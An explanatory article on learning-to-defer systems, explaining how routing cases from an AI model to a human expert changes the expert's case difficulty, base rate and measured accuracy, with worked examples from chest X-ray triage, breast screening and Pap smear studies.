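# How human experts' accuracy changes on the cases an AI system passes to them

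## How a model decides which cases to pass to a human

In deferral, an AI model decides some cases alone and a human expert decides the rest. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) describes how Facebook and other platforms have moderated content this way, with an algorithm filtering out what is easy to detect and human moderators screening what remains. The router is the part of the system that decides who handles each case, and the deferred set is the group of cases it passes to the human. Whoever runs such a system usually knows how accurate the expert is on all cases, but her accuracy may be different on the deferred set, which is all she sees once the router is in use.

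ChestLink, a chest X-ray product from the company Oxipit, is a simple example. According to Oxipit's *What is ‘autonomous reporting’ in medical imaging?*, the software writes the final report when it is highly confident that an X-ray shows no abnormality. If there is any suspicion of an abnormality, it passes the X-ray to the hospital's radiologist. Oxipit says this can automate up to 30% of the daily workload, and it expects the radiologist to find most of the remaining patients healthy too. ChestLink has the European CE mark for autonomous use. Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026) explain in *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* that it could not currently work this way in the UK, because the rules on medical radiation require a human operator to sign off every report. They also worry that radiologists who rarely see a normal X-ray may gradually change what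 they call normal.

### Measuring the router and the expert

In a trial at five UK hospital sites, described in *AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs*, Storey, Chung and colleagues (2026) ran a commercial model on 63,083 adult chest X-rays over 12 months without letting its output affect care. The model classified 12,422 of them as normal and 50,661 as abnormal.

Coverage is the share of all cases that the model decides itself. If the hospitals had let the software close every X-ray it classified as normal, coverage would have been 20%. Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*, reviewed 11 studies and found coverage from 15.0% to 99.8%. The study with the highest coverage used about a million X-rays from India, but the software missed 1,011 of the 3,033 abnormal ones.

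The base rate, called prevalence in medicine, is the share of cases in a set that belong to a given class. The figures from Storey and colleagues imply that about 47% of all their X-rays were abnormal. Of the X-rays the software flagged, 57% were abnormal.

Sensitivity is the share of truly positive cases that a reader, human or machine, calls positive. The software's sensitivity was 97%, so it flagged 97 of every 100 abnormal X-rays. Specificity is the share of truly negative cases that the reader calls negative. Here it was only 35%, so about two in three normal X-rays would still have gone to a radiologist. Overall accuracy combines the two, weighted by the base rate:

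$$\text{accuracy} = \text{base rate} \times \text{sensitivity} + (1 - \text{base rate}) \times \text{specificity}$$

For this software it is roughly 64%, which is poor for a tool meant to avoid missing disease and is a reason to keep the two components separate.

Sensitivity and specificity both depend on the decision threshold, which is how much evidence a reader requires before calling a case positive. A radiologist who reports every faint shadow as a possible nodule has a low threshold, so she misses few nodules but raises many false alarms. Developers face the same trade-off when they set a model's threshold. Nash and colleagues cite studies that raised sensitivity above 99% for autonomous reporting, which lowered specificity to between 28% and 67%.

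Discriminability is how well a reader can tell positive from negative cases, whatever threshold she uses. Psychologists often measure it with a quantity written d′ ("d-prime"):

$$d' = z(\text{sensitivity}) + z(\text{specificity})$$

where z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a bell curve. The formula assumes that the evidence from positive cases and the evidence from negative cases follow bell curves of equal width. Take a radiologist with 84% sensitivity and 84% specificity, which gives a d′ of about 2. If she lowers her threshold, she might move to 93% and 69%. Her d′ is still about 2, so she has become readier to call things abnormal without getting any better at seeing them. A colleague who manages 93% on both has a d′ of about 3 and really does see more. A change in sensitivity alone can't settle which of these has happened.

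### Deferring when the model is unsure

The older way to build a router uses only the model's confidence. In selective prediction, or classification with a reject option, the model answers when its confidence is high enough and abstains otherwise. The idea goes back to C. K. Chow's work on character recognition in the 1950s. The usual modern form, used in *Classification with Reject Option* (2025), takes the largest probability the model assigns to any class and rejects the case if it falls below a threshold. Raising the threshold makes the remaining answers safer but rejects more cases.

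*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two reasons a model can have to abstain, ambiguity and novelty. An X-ray is ambiguous if both sick and healthy patients produce images like it. It is novel if the training data held few or no similar images, as when a model trained on adults is shown a child's X-ray. A low top probability is a natural sign of ambiguity but a less reliable sign of novelty, because neural networks sometimes assign high probabilities to inputs unlike any in their training data.

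Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, showed how a user can set the threshold by choosing a tolerable error rate. Their procedure ranks labelled cases by a trained network's confidence and searches for a cut-off. For each candidate cut-off, it counts the errors among the higher-confidence cases and uses that count to calculate how high the true error rate could plausibly be. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, their network misclassified about 6.5% of all images. The procedure let them guarantee, with 99.9% probability, an error rate below 1% on the images the network answered, which were more than 78% of the total.

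That guarantee covers only the cases the model keeps. The mathematics of selective prediction either limits how many cases the model may reject or sets a fixed penalty for each one, and it doesn't include the human who receives them. If the penalty is c, the model should answer whenever it is at least 1 − c confident. A hospital that used this rule would be assuming that the radiologist is equally likely to read any deferred X-ray correctly.

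### Deferring when the human is likelier to be right

In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) objected that selective prediction ignores how well the human does on each case, and they proposed learning to defer. They give the example of a model that detects melanoma but does badly on melanomas without pigment. Selective prediction would pass those cases to the doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at them than the model, the patient is better off with the model's uncertain prediction. They showed that selective prediction with a fixed penalty for each case passed on is the special case of learning to defer in which the human has the same expected loss on every case.

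Experiments on this idea used simulated decision-makers because data on real ones were hard to get. In one experiment, the task was to predict which criminal defendants would reoffend, and the simulated human's predictions for younger defendants were flipped 30% of the time to make them unreliable. The learned router sent the human fewer young defendants and more older ones than selective prediction did.

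Mozannar and Sontag put the goal in a form that most later work has kept. The system should minimise

$$L(h,r) = \mathbb{E}\big[(1-r(x))\,\mathbf{1}\{h(x)\neq y\} + r(x)\,\mathbf{1}\{m\neq y\}\big]$$

Here x is the model's input for a case, such as the pixels of an X-ray, and y is the true class. The classifier's answer is h(x) and the expert's answer is m. The router r(x) equals 0 if the model keeps the case and 1 if the case goes to the expert. The symbol **1**{…} equals 1 when the statement in the braces is true and 0 when it is false, and 𝔼 is the average over cases and over the expert's answers to them. For each case the router makes one of the two terms zero, so L, which researchers call the joint 0-1 loss, is the error rate of the human and the model together.

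The best router follows from looking at a single case. If the model keeps it, the best answer is the likeliest class, and the chance of an error is 1 − max P(y|x), where the maximum runs over the classes. If the expert takes it, the chance of an error is 1 − P(m=y|x). So the ideal rule is to defer when

$$P(m=y\mid x) \;\geq\; \max_{y} P(y\mid x)$$

Comparing the model's confidence with the expert's accuracy on similar cases can reverse the decisions a confidence threshold would make. Suppose the model's most likely class has a probability of 0.70 on one X-ray, and the radiologist gets similar X-rays right 60% of the time. The model should keep that case. On a second X-ray, the model's probability is 0.95, but the radiologist is right 99% of the time on X-rays like it, perhaps because she also has the patient's history. That case should go to her, although the model is far more confident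 about it than about the first.

Taken literally, the rule defers a case even when the human is only slightly more accurate, which could overwhelm a busy department. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (Pugnana, De Toni and colleagues, 2025) describes two standard remedies: adding a fixed penalty for each deferral, or capping the share of cases that may go to the expert. Under a cap, the best policy is to defer the cases where deferral reduces expected error the most. The paper proves this for a broader design, which includes ordinary deferral as a special case, where the expert can supply any useful information and a second model gives the final answer.

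The two probabilities in the rule are unknown, so a system has to learn from examples that record a case, its true class and the expert's answer. The usual training methods can't minimize the joint loss directly, because they need a loss that changes smoothly and a count of errors changes in jumps. Mozannar and Sontag therefore devised a surrogate, a smooth loss that leads to the same answer. They give the classifier one extra output, "defer", and the probabilities of all the outputs sum to one. Every training example raises the output for its true class, and if the expert got that example right, it raises "defer" as well. The more often the expert is right on a certain kind of case, the more often training raises "defer" there, so "defer" becomes the largest output for the cases that should be deferred under the ideal rule. Mozannar and Sontag proved that, with unlimited data and a flexible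 enough model, the classifier defers exactly as the ideal rule requires, a property called consistency.

An alternative is to train one network to classify and another to predict when the expert will be right, then compare their confidence. This method is also consistent, but it needs more data. In a test with 2,000 training images from CIFAR-10, the simulated expert classified five of the ten classes perfectly and guessed on the others. The combined system reached 70.12% accuracy with the surrogate and 62.33% with two separate networks.

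### What the rule takes for granted about the expert

The ideal rule depends on the expert only through P(m=y|x), the probability that the expert's answer is correct for a given case. In Mozannar and Sontag's formulation, the distribution of the expert's answer depends on the case and its true class, but not on the router. Under this fixed-expert assumption, a radiologist is equally likely to read a particular X-ray correctly whether it arrives in her ordinary workload or among a hundred others that software flagged as suspicious. Madras and colleagues describe the human decision-maker as a "fixed, unknown black-box", and Pugnana and colleagues as "another fixed predictor". Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *Too Much of the Same*, explicitly state the assumption that human performance is independent of the deferral policy, and they dispute it.

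Many of the experiments also rely on the assumption that experts answer a deferred case just as they would have answered it in the full set. For one test, Mozannar and Sontag used a dataset in which about fifty people had labelled each image, and they simulated an expert by drawing from those labels. The simulated expert alone was right 95.22% of the time. The combined system, which deferred nearly half the images to the expert, was right 96.29% of the time. The labellers had never worked with a router, so the gain holds only for an expert who would answer each image the same way after a router selected it.

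In *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026) add time to the rule for passing cases to an expert, so that the rule can account for a radiologist's accuracy falling over a long shift and recovering after lunch. They model the expert's accuracy as changing with time, regardless of which cases the expert has been sent. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026), a theoretical paper on choosing among several experts, lists changes in expert behaviour as outside the scope of its analysis.

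The fixed-expert assumption allows an expert's accuracy to vary from case to case. The ideal rule uses her accuracy on the case at hand rather than her overall average, so it still works for a radiologist who is right on 98% of clear fractures and 70% of faint nodules. If the router sends her mostly nodules, a composition effect will lower her average even though she reads each X-ray just as before. A hospital that quotes her old average will be wrong about her accuracy on the deferred cases, but the router may still be sending her the right ones.

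The fixed-expert assumption fails when the expert reads the same nodule differently because of the other X-rays around it. This behavioural effect is a more serious problem for the theory because the derivation above treated each case separately, comparing two fixed error rates. If deferring one X-ray changes her accuracy on the next, a router can't decide the two cases separately, and following the rule no longer guarantees the lowest joint error.

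## How routing changes the difficulty and base rate of the expert's cases

Let a(x; π) be the probability that the expert judges case x correctly when a policy π decides which cases reach her. Under the fixed-expert assumption, π makes no difference to this number. Without that assumption, her accuracy on the deferred set is the average of a(x; π) over the cases the router sends her:

$$A_{\text{deferred}} = \mathbb{E}\big[a(x;\pi)\mid r(x)=1\big]$$

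Let π₀ be the old arrangement, in which she read everything. The accuracy a hospital usually knows, A_all, is the average of a(x; π₀) over all cases. The gap between the two figures has two parts:

$$A_{\text{deferred}}-A_{\text{all}}=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}[a(x;\pi_0)\mid r(x)=1]-\mathbb{E}[a(x;\pi_0)]}_{\text{composition effect}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}[a(x;\pi)-a(x;\pi_0)\mid r(x)=1]}_{\text{behavioural effect}}$$

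The composition effect is the difference between the expert's accuracy on the deferred cases and on all cases, assuming she works as she did before the router was introduced. The behavioural effect is the change in her accuracy on the deferred cases after the router is introduced.

A fact-checking experiment at Google DeepMind isolates the effect of case difficulty on human accuracy. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked 475 people to judge whether sentences written by Google's Gemini model were accurate. The majority vote was right on 80.6% of all 1,918 sentences, but on only 71.3% of the 280 sentences where an AI fact-checker had low confidence. No router had chosen the sentences these people saw, so the 9.3-point drop comes entirely from the difficulty of the 280. Passing those sentences to people would still help, because the AI was right on only 60.5%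 of them. Combining the human majority vote on those sentences with the AI's answers on the rest gave 89.3% accuracy, against 87.7% for the AI alone. The researchers chose the confidence threshold that worked best on these same sentences, which probably inflates the result a little.

In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021), participants looked for animals in 80 wildlife-camera photographs that a model had deferred. The experiment paired the photographs at random with different messages, and participants did better when they were told that the model had deferred but not what it had predicted. The messages caused this change rather than the surrounding cases, but it shows that a person's accuracy on a deferred case can change while the case stays the same.

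The behavioural term also includes the effect of anything else that changed between the two measurements. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists whose specificity on mammograms was 82.74% in the early morning and 71.70% in the late morning. A hospital that tested its radiologists in the early morning before installing a router, and in the late morning afterwards, could easily attribute the difference to the router.

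### When deferral lowers accuracy

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 X-rays, of which 700 are easy and 300 are hard. Its radiologist is right on 98% of the easy ones and 75% of the hard ones, so she gets 686 + 225 = 911 right, or 91.1%. The router then defers 200 X-rays, 180 hard and 20 easy. If she reads each one just as before, her accuracy on them is

$$\frac{180\times 0.75+20\times 0.98}{200}=\frac{154.6}{200}=77.3\%$$

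The composition effect is −13.8 points. If the hospital measured her accuracy on the deferred set at 72%, the remaining 5.3-point drop would be a behavioural effect.

Suppose the model would have been right on 80% of those 200 X-rays, or 160. Deferring them then loses about five correct answers, even if the radiologist's behaviour doesn't change. A manager who used the radiologist's old average would have expected 182 correct answers, a gain of 22.

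Formal evaluations can make the same mistake. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, a framework from the company Scale AI for deciding whether an AI agent is reliable enough to deploy, write the accuracy of the whole system as

$$R(\tau)=c(\tau)\,a(\tau)+(1-c(\tau))\,a_h(\tau)$$

Here τ is the confidence threshold, c is coverage, a is the model's accuracy on the cases it keeps, and a_h is the human's accuracy on the rest. They warn that a_h may depend on τ, since a more selective policy may send people harder cases. When nobody has recorded human answers on the routed cases, the framework lets the user assume a constant a_h, and it can report the lowest a_h at which the system would still meet its target. This minimum is a sensible safeguard if the user compares it with the expert's accuracy on deferred cases. In the X-ray example, a minimum of 85% would look safe next to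 the 91.1% figure, but the expert's accuracy on deferred cases was 77.3%.

Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues (2024), in *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems*, recommend measuring the human's accuracy minus the model's on the deferred cases. Multiplying this difference by the share of cases deferred gives the change in the whole system's accuracy due to deferral. For the invented hospital, that change is 0.2 × (77.3 − 80), or about −0.5 percentage points.

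They calculated the difference for seven routers on one synthetic and four real datasets. With the best router for each dataset and 90% coverage, the human was 29.5 points more accurate than the model on deferred tweets and 26.5 points more accurate on deferred photographs of everyday objects. Because the router deferred only a tenth of the cases, deferring raised the whole system's accuracy by about 3 points on each of these datasets. On images of galaxies, the human was less accurate than the model on the deferred set whenever coverage was below 70%. At 80% and 90% coverage the human seemed slightly more accurate, but the difference was not statistically significant.

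The human answers in the real datasets came from annotators working without a router. Palomba and colleagues also assume that the outcome on one case doesn't depend on where the router sends the others. Their results therefore exclude any behavioural effect and measure only the effect of case selection.

Deferral can lower accuracy considerably when the model's hard cases are even harder for people. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5-mini with more than 420 people recruited online on questions that tested knowledge, fact-checking, reading of long texts and detection of deception. On the questions where the model was least confident, it was right 37.7% of the time and unaided people were right 28.4% of the time. Handing all of those questions to people would have lowered accuracy on them by more than 9 percentage points.

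People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of all the questions. A perfect router could therefore have added at most about 9 points to the model's 68.9% accuracy, and routing by confidence added 0.4 points. The participants were not specialists, and some of the questions came from graduate-level science tests, so the results are weak evidence about how a radiologist would do when reading X-rays. They do show that a model's low confidence is a poor reason by itself to expect better answers from a person.

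### Estimating the expert's accuracy case by case

A router that can predict the expert's accuracy on each case avoids the loss in the X-ray example. Suppose the model has an 80% chance of being right on each of the 200 deferred X-rays. The radiologist's accuracy is 75% on the hard X-rays and 98% on the easy ones, so the ideal rule leaves the 180 hard cases to the model and defers only the 20 easy ones. The expected number of correct answers is 180 × 0.80 + 20 × 0.98 = 163.6, compared with 160 for the model alone and 154.6 for the radiologist alone.

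Deferral helps most with cases like these X-rays, which are easy for the expert but on which the model has low confidence.

The estimates have to come from cases the expert has already answered, which may include few hard ones. If she got 30 of 40 hard X-rays right, a 95% confidence interval for her accuracy on them runs from roughly 62% to 88%. The model's 80% is inside that range, so the hospital can't tell whether she or the model is better. Narrowing the interval to 5 points either way takes about 290 hard X-rays. If 30% of X-rays are hard and nobody knows in advance which ones, she would have to read nearly 1,000 to get that many.

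Research datasets have the same problem. One of the datasets that Palomba and colleagues used has about 4,400 chest X-rays with human readings. They kept a fifth of these for testing, so when the model handled 90% of cases, they had fewer than 90 deferred X-rays on which to compare it with the human. Theoretical work often avoids the problem by assuming that the experts' answers are available. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer*, for example, requires training examples that include the experts' answers and does not analyze what happens when answers are missing.

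More data won't help if the router's inputs leave out what makes a case hard for the expert. Suppose she is right 95% of the time when she can compare an X-ray with an earlier one from the same patient, and 65% of the time when she can't. Half the patients have an earlier X-ray, but the router's only input is the current image, so its best estimate of her accuracy is 80% on every case. If the model is right 85% of the time, the router passes no cases to her, and the system is right 85% of the time. If the router's inputs also included whether the patient had an earlier X-ray, it would pass her the cases that did and leave the rest to the model, and the system would be right 90% of the time.

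Pugnana and colleagues construct a more extreme example, in which the system has a patient's vital signs but can get the oral medical history only through the human expert. No deferral rule in their example is right more than half the time, although a model with both would always be right. A better estimate of the expert's accuracy would not solve this problem, because the right answer needs information from both sides and deferral uses only one side's information for each case.

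The router's estimate of the model's accuracy can also be wrong. Xu and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini's confidence was distributed similarly over its correct and incorrect answers. If a router can't identify where the model is likely to be wrong, it can't determine which cases to defer, even with perfect information about the expert.

An estimate that is right on average may also hide differences between groups of patients. In the chest X-ray data, Palomba and colleagues found that at 80% coverage the human was 26.2 points more accurate than the model on deferred X-rays of men. For women, the human's advantage was smaller and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

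### How the base rate changes

Routing also changes how many positive cases the expert sees. Let p be the base rate among all cases, d₁ the share of positive cases that the router defers, and d₀ the share of negative cases that it defers. Bayes' rule gives the base rate in the deferred set:

$$p_{\text{deferred}}=\frac{p\,d_1}{p\,d_1+(1-p)\,d_0}$$

It is often easier to work with odds, the number of positive cases for each negative one:

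$$\frac{p_{\text{deferred}}}{1-p_{\text{deferred}}}=\frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{d_1}{d_0}$$

The base rate among the expert's cases rises if the router defers a larger share of the positives than of the negatives, and falls if it defers a smaller share.

In a hypothetical breast screening programme, 60 of 10,000 screens show cancer. Software closes 7,000 screens as clearly normal, including 3 with cancer, and passes the other 3,000 to radiologists. The radiologists therefore receive 57 of the 60 cancers (95%) and about 30% of the normal screens. The base rate of cancer is 1.9% in the screens they read, compared with 0.6% in the whole programme.

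If a router closes only the cases that look negative, d₁ is the software's sensitivity and d₀ is one minus its specificity. In the UK chest X-ray trial by Storey and colleagues, routing multiplied the odds that an X-ray was abnormal by 0.97/0.65, or about 1.5, so 57% of the flagged X-rays were abnormal, compared with 47% of all X-rays.

A higher base rate can make a radiologist look better without any change in her reading. Suppose she detects 85% of cancers and correctly clears 95% of normal screens. On the full set she recalls 51 women with cancer and 497 without, so 9% of her recalls are cancers. With the same sensitivity and specificity on the deferred set, 25% of her recalls would be cancers. Her specificity would probably fall, though, because the software has removed the most easily recognised normal screens (a spectrum effect).

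Now suppose the software also handles clear positives, by sending those women straight for further tests. It picks out 45 of the 3,000 remaining screens, and 40 of those are cancers. The radiologists receive the other 2,955 screens, which include 17 cancers, so their base rate is back to 0.6%. If the software had picked out 55 screens with 50 cancers, the base rate would have been 0.2%, lower than in the screened population. The cancers left for the radiologists would also be less obvious, since the most obvious ones would never reach them.

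A router that defers whenever the model's confidence is low closes both clear positives and clear negatives without the expert, so the base rate among the expert's cases could rise or fall. It usually rises when positives are rare. Suppose that 3.2% of X-rays show a disease and that a model with a d′ of 2 gives correct probabilities. Because so few patients are ill, it takes strong evidence to raise the model's probability of disease above 50%, and that probability is seldom close to 100%.

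If the evidence again follows two bell curves of equal width, and this model defers every X-ray on which its top probability is below 93%, it defers about 10% of all X-rays. These include 8% of the healthy patients and 70% of the ill ones, so 22% of the deferred patients are ill. The model labels 27% of the ill patients healthy without deferring them, and only 2% ill. Ill patients are overrepresented among the deferred cases even though the model's probabilities are exactly right.

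*Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) found the same tendency in most of the 18 methods it tested on seven datasets in which the rarer class made up at most a quarter of the cases. When the model kept 70% of the cases, 11 methods more than halved that class's share among them, so its share among the other 30% must have more than doubled. Only two methods avoided the problem, both based on AUC, a measure of how well a classifier ranks positive cases above negative ones.

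### Router experiments on rare classes

Pesenti and colleagues tested whether routers that account for the human do the same. They compared Selective Prediction, which uses only the classifier's confidence, with two methods that also learn from the human's answers. Compare Confidence uses one model to predict the class and another to predict the human's errors. Realizable Surrogate trains the classifier and the deferral score together, using a loss designed for this. For each method, they set the threshold on separate data to reach a chosen coverage.

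One of their four datasets contained chest X-rays to be checked for pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. Only 3.21% of the training images were positive. At 90% coverage, a router that ignored the class would defer about 10% of the positives. The Realizable Surrogate method deferred 38.1% of them, Compare Confidence 46% and Selective Prediction 48.3%. Positives were overrepresented in the deferred set at every coverage level, and more so at higher coverage.

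If the test images had the same base rate as the training images, these figures imply that 12% to 16% of the deferred X-rays showed a collapsed lung. A radiologist used to one positive in thirty would see one in every six to eight. Most of her X-rays would still be negative, and the model would decide more than half of the positives alone.

The other three datasets contained galaxies to classify as smooth or non-smooth; tweets to classify as hate speech, merely offensive language or neither; and photographs of ten kinds of object. Pesenti and colleagues removed examples of one class from each dataset's training data, retrained the system and measured that class's share of the deferred set. Coverage was 90% throughout. The table shows how the share grew as the class became rarer in training.

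| Dataset | Realizable Surrogate | Selective Prediction | Compare Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Galaxies | 51.3% to 89.7% | 53.2% to 91.2% | 45.9% to 67.4% |
| Tweets | 47.2% to 92.5% | 47.4% to 91.9% | 50.2% to 89.8% |
| Objects | 5.6% to 29.9% | 6.8% to 27.3% | 6.5% to 33.0% |

Modelling the human made little difference in most of these tests. Compare Confidence was noticeably less affected on the galaxies, but on the objects it ended with the highest share of the three methods. A classifier that has seen few examples of a class tends to be unsure about it, which explains the result for Selective Prediction. The other two methods also depend on how well the classifier does, so they are more likely to defer cases from a class on which it performs poorly.

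Sending the expert a disproportionate share of one class, which Pesenti and colleagues call a sampling bias, isn't necessarily a mistake. If radiologists recognise a collapsed lung better than the model does, an ideal router would send them more of those X-rays. Any harm comes from how the expert responds to the new mix of cases. In a user study, Pesenti and colleagues found that skewed sets changed people's accuracy.

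The thinning experiments also show that an expert's base rate can change even when the mix of patients stays the same. If a hospital replaced its model with one trained on fewer examples of collapsed lung and kept coverage at 90%, the share of collapsed lungs among the radiologist's X-rays could rise sharply. The hospital would not detect this rise by monitoring coverage alone.

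## Why diagnostic accuracy depends on the mix of patients

In the breast screening example, the base rate changed but the radiologist's sensitivity and specificity did not. Doctors often treat these two figures as fixed properties of a test or reader that carry over from one hospital to another. By definition, adding more sick patients to a set can't in itself change either figure.

Sensitivity and specificity can both change, however, if the kinds of sick or healthy patients in the set change. Barton, Ethier and colleagues (2017), in *An ontological analysis of medical Bayesian indicators of performance*, give the example of rheumatoid factor, an antibody that they suppose about 80% of people with rheumatoid arthritis have. A perfect blood test for the antibody would have a sensitivity of 80% for the arthritis. It would detect every patient who has the antibody and none of those who lack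 it, so the 80% doesn't describe any single patient's chances. In juvenile arthritis, the antibody is more common when the disease starts later, so the same test is more sensitive in older patients. Barton and colleagues conclude that sensitivity depends on the group of people tested as well as on the test and the disease.

In *Problems of spectrum and bias in evaluating the efficacy of diagnostic tests*, Ransohoff and Feinstein (1978) reviewed a series of investigations to find out why many tests had proved worthless after a promising start. They found two problems that could inflate sensitivity and specificity. A study might include too narrow a range of sick and healthy patients, or it might let the test result and the diagnosis influence each other.

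Case-control studies, which recruit sick and healthy people separately, are especially prone to the first problem. According to Pavlou, Kurtz and Song (2021), in *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, the patients in these studies tend to be "the sickest of the sick" and the controls the "healthiest of the healthy". They cite a review of 184 studies in which case-control designs overstated diagnostic performance about threefold, compared with designs that recruit everyone from one population.

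*The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) gives the example of an imaginary family doctor who is considering a test for bacterial infection. One report compared 40 infected patients from a hospital ear, nose and throat clinic with 60 orthopaedic patients and found that the test had 97% sensitivity and 97% specificity. Another report used the general population and found 72% sensitivity and 92% specificity. If 10% of the doctor's patients have a bacterial infection, the first report's figures imply that a patient who tests positive has a 78% chance of being infected, while the second's imply a 50% chance.

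Researchers came to call this problem spectrum bias. Usher-Smith and colleagues prefer "spectrum effect" because performance really differs between groups of patients, even in well-designed studies.

### Severity, mimics and borderline cases

Mild disease is usually harder to detect than severe disease. In *Sensitivity is not an intrinsic property of a diagnostic test*, Lunet, Peleteiro and colleagues (2009) studied how accurately pathologists detect *Helicobacter pylori*, a stomach bacterium, under a microscope. The same two experienced pathologists examined biopsies from 106 shipyard workers in Portugal and 102 hospital patients in Mozambique, all with indigestion. A DNA test served as the reference standard, the method used to determine who really had the infection.

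The pathologists found 100 of 104 infections in the Portuguese patients (96.2%) but only 63 of 95 in the Mozambican patients (66.3%). The base rates were similar, at 98% and 93%, so they can't explain the 30-point gap. Lunet and colleagues think the pathologists missed more infections in the Mozambican patients because those patients had fewer bacteria in their stomachs. Among the infections that both methods detected, 20.6% in Mozambique and 5.0% in Portugal had a low density of bacteria. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence is indirect because nobody could grade the density of the infections that the pathologists missed.

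Specificity depends on how many of the patients without the disease have something that looks like it. Usher-Smith and colleagues mention a hormone that doctors measure to help diagnose heart failure, but that can also be high in people with kidney failure or high blood pressure in the lungs. A test for this hormone will produce more false alarms on a kidney ward than among healthy volunteers. Similarly, a radiologist looking for lung nodules will have a lower specificity if many of her patients have old lung scars.

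Borderline cases affect both figures. Doctors diagnose diabetes when fasting blood glucose reaches 7.0 mmol/L, but any measurement contains some error. If the error has a standard deviation of 0.5, the test will miss 42% of people whose true level is 7.1 and about one in a thousand of those whose true level is 8.5. Its sensitivity therefore depends on how many of the diabetics have true levels just above 7.0.

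Usher-Smith and colleagues simulated this situation in two ways. They first gave the population a single bell curve of true values and moved its average while keeping the diagnostic threshold fixed. As the disease became rarer, a larger share of the people who had it were close to the threshold. Sensitivity fell and specificity rose, each varying by about 30%. The second simulation used two separate humps, one of mostly healthy people and one of mostly ill people, which left fewer people near the threshold. When 20% of people had the disease, sensitivity was 98% and specificity was 99%, compared with 85% and 95% in the first simulation.

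A router that closes the clearest cases itself has the opposite effect to a case-control study. It leaves the reader with patients close to the threshold on either side, so her sensitivity and specificity can both fall even if the base rate stays the same.

### Smears from women who had already had an abnormal result

Elie and Coste (2008), in *A methodological framework to distinguish spectrum effects from spectrum biases*, analysed data on 1,781 women who had a Papanicolaou smear, in which a reader examines cells from the cervix under a microscope. Every woman also had a colposcopy, a magnified examination of the cervix, and a biopsy if it showed anything abnormal. Most had come for routine screening, but 461, a group much like a deferred set, were at a referral clinic because an earlier smear had been abnormal.

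Readers examined the slides once under ordinary conditions. Two pathologists then reread them separately, without knowing the woman's history or where she had come from, and resolved any disagreements.

| | Routine screening | Referral clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 1,320 | 461 |
| Base rate of disease | 5% | 62% |
| Sensitivity, ordinary reading | 70% | 93% |
| Specificity, ordinary reading | 94% | 60% |
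| Sensitivity, blinded reading | 75% | 89% |
| Specificity, blinded reading | 92% | 77% |

In the ordinary reading, sensitivity was 23 points higher at the referral clinic and specificity was 34 points lower. In the blinded reading, these gaps were 14 and 15 points. A reader who knows that a woman's last smear was abnormal may be more willing to call a faint change positive, which would be a behavioural effect. The blinded reading also had a second pathologist, so blinding may not account for the whole reduction.

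The gaps that remained probably reflect differences between the women themselves. Elie and Coste found similar gaps between women who tested positive for human papillomavirus (HPV), the virus that causes cervical cancer and changes how the cells look, and women who didn't. In the blinded reading, sensitivity was 92% for women with a positive HPV test and 64% for the others, while specificity was 76% and 93%, respectively. The ordinary reading gave almost the same figures.

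Elie and Coste use the two terms for different things, following earlier work by Goehring and colleagues. A spectrum effect is any difference in sensitivity or specificity between groups of patients. It becomes a spectrum bias if it also changes the likelihood ratios, which doctors use to work out how probable the disease is after a test. For a positive result, the ratio is

$$LR_+=\frac{\text{sensitivity}}{1-\text{specificity}}$$

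Multiplying the odds of disease before the test by the positive likelihood ratio gives the odds after a positive result. In the ordinary reading of the smears, this ratio was 12.3 in routine screening and 2.3 at the referral clinic. For all 1,781 women together, it was about 8.7. A doctor at the referral clinic who used 8.7 would estimate a 93% chance of disease for a woman with a positive smear, but the chance based on the clinic's own figures is 79%.

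A second ratio, (1 − sensitivity)/specificity, is used in the same way for negative results. The two ratios together determine sensitivity and specificity, so if sensitivity or specificity changes, at least one ratio must change too. In practice, the difference between a spectrum effect and a spectrum bias is therefore a matter of degree, and depends on whether the ratios change enough to matter or to be detected in the data.

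### How much of the link with prevalence comes from study design

Usher-Smith and colleagues also describe a review that used 23 meta-analyses to test whether accuracy varies with prevalence in general. Each meta-analysis combined at least ten studies of one diagnostic test, and together they covered 416 studies. In about a third of the meta-analyses, sensitivity or specificity varied significantly with prevalence. On average, specificity fell by between 0.1 and 0.5 percentage points for each one-point rise in prevalence, and sensitivity had no consistent trend.

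In the UK chest X-ray trial, the base rate was 10 points higher among the flagged X-rays than among all X-rays. Going by the review's average, the radiologists' specificity would be one to five points lower on the flagged X-rays. That average comes from comparing separate studies, which differ in many other ways, so it is a poor guide to what happens when software selects the patients.

Some of those other differences are in how researchers designed the studies. Leeflang, Bossuyt and Irwig, in *Sensitivity and specificity do vary with disease prevalence*, list three real reasons for a link between accuracy and prevalence: more severe disease, selection by earlier tests, and readers' expectations about how common the disease is. They also list three ways a study can produce a link artificially:

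- It leaves out patients who are difficult to classify.
- It checks the true diagnosis only for some patients, or checks it differently depending on the test result.
- Its reference standard makes mistakes.

An imperfect reference standard can make measured accuracy depend strongly on the share of patients who are sick, even when the reader never makes a mistake. Suppose a hospital compares a perfect radiologist's answers with a reference standard that is wrong for 5% of sick patients and 5% of healthy ones. If half the patients are sick, her measured sensitivity and specificity are both 95%. If only 5% are sick, half of the patients labeled sick by the reference standard are healthy, so her measured sensitivity drops to 50%. Her measured specificity rises to 99.7%.

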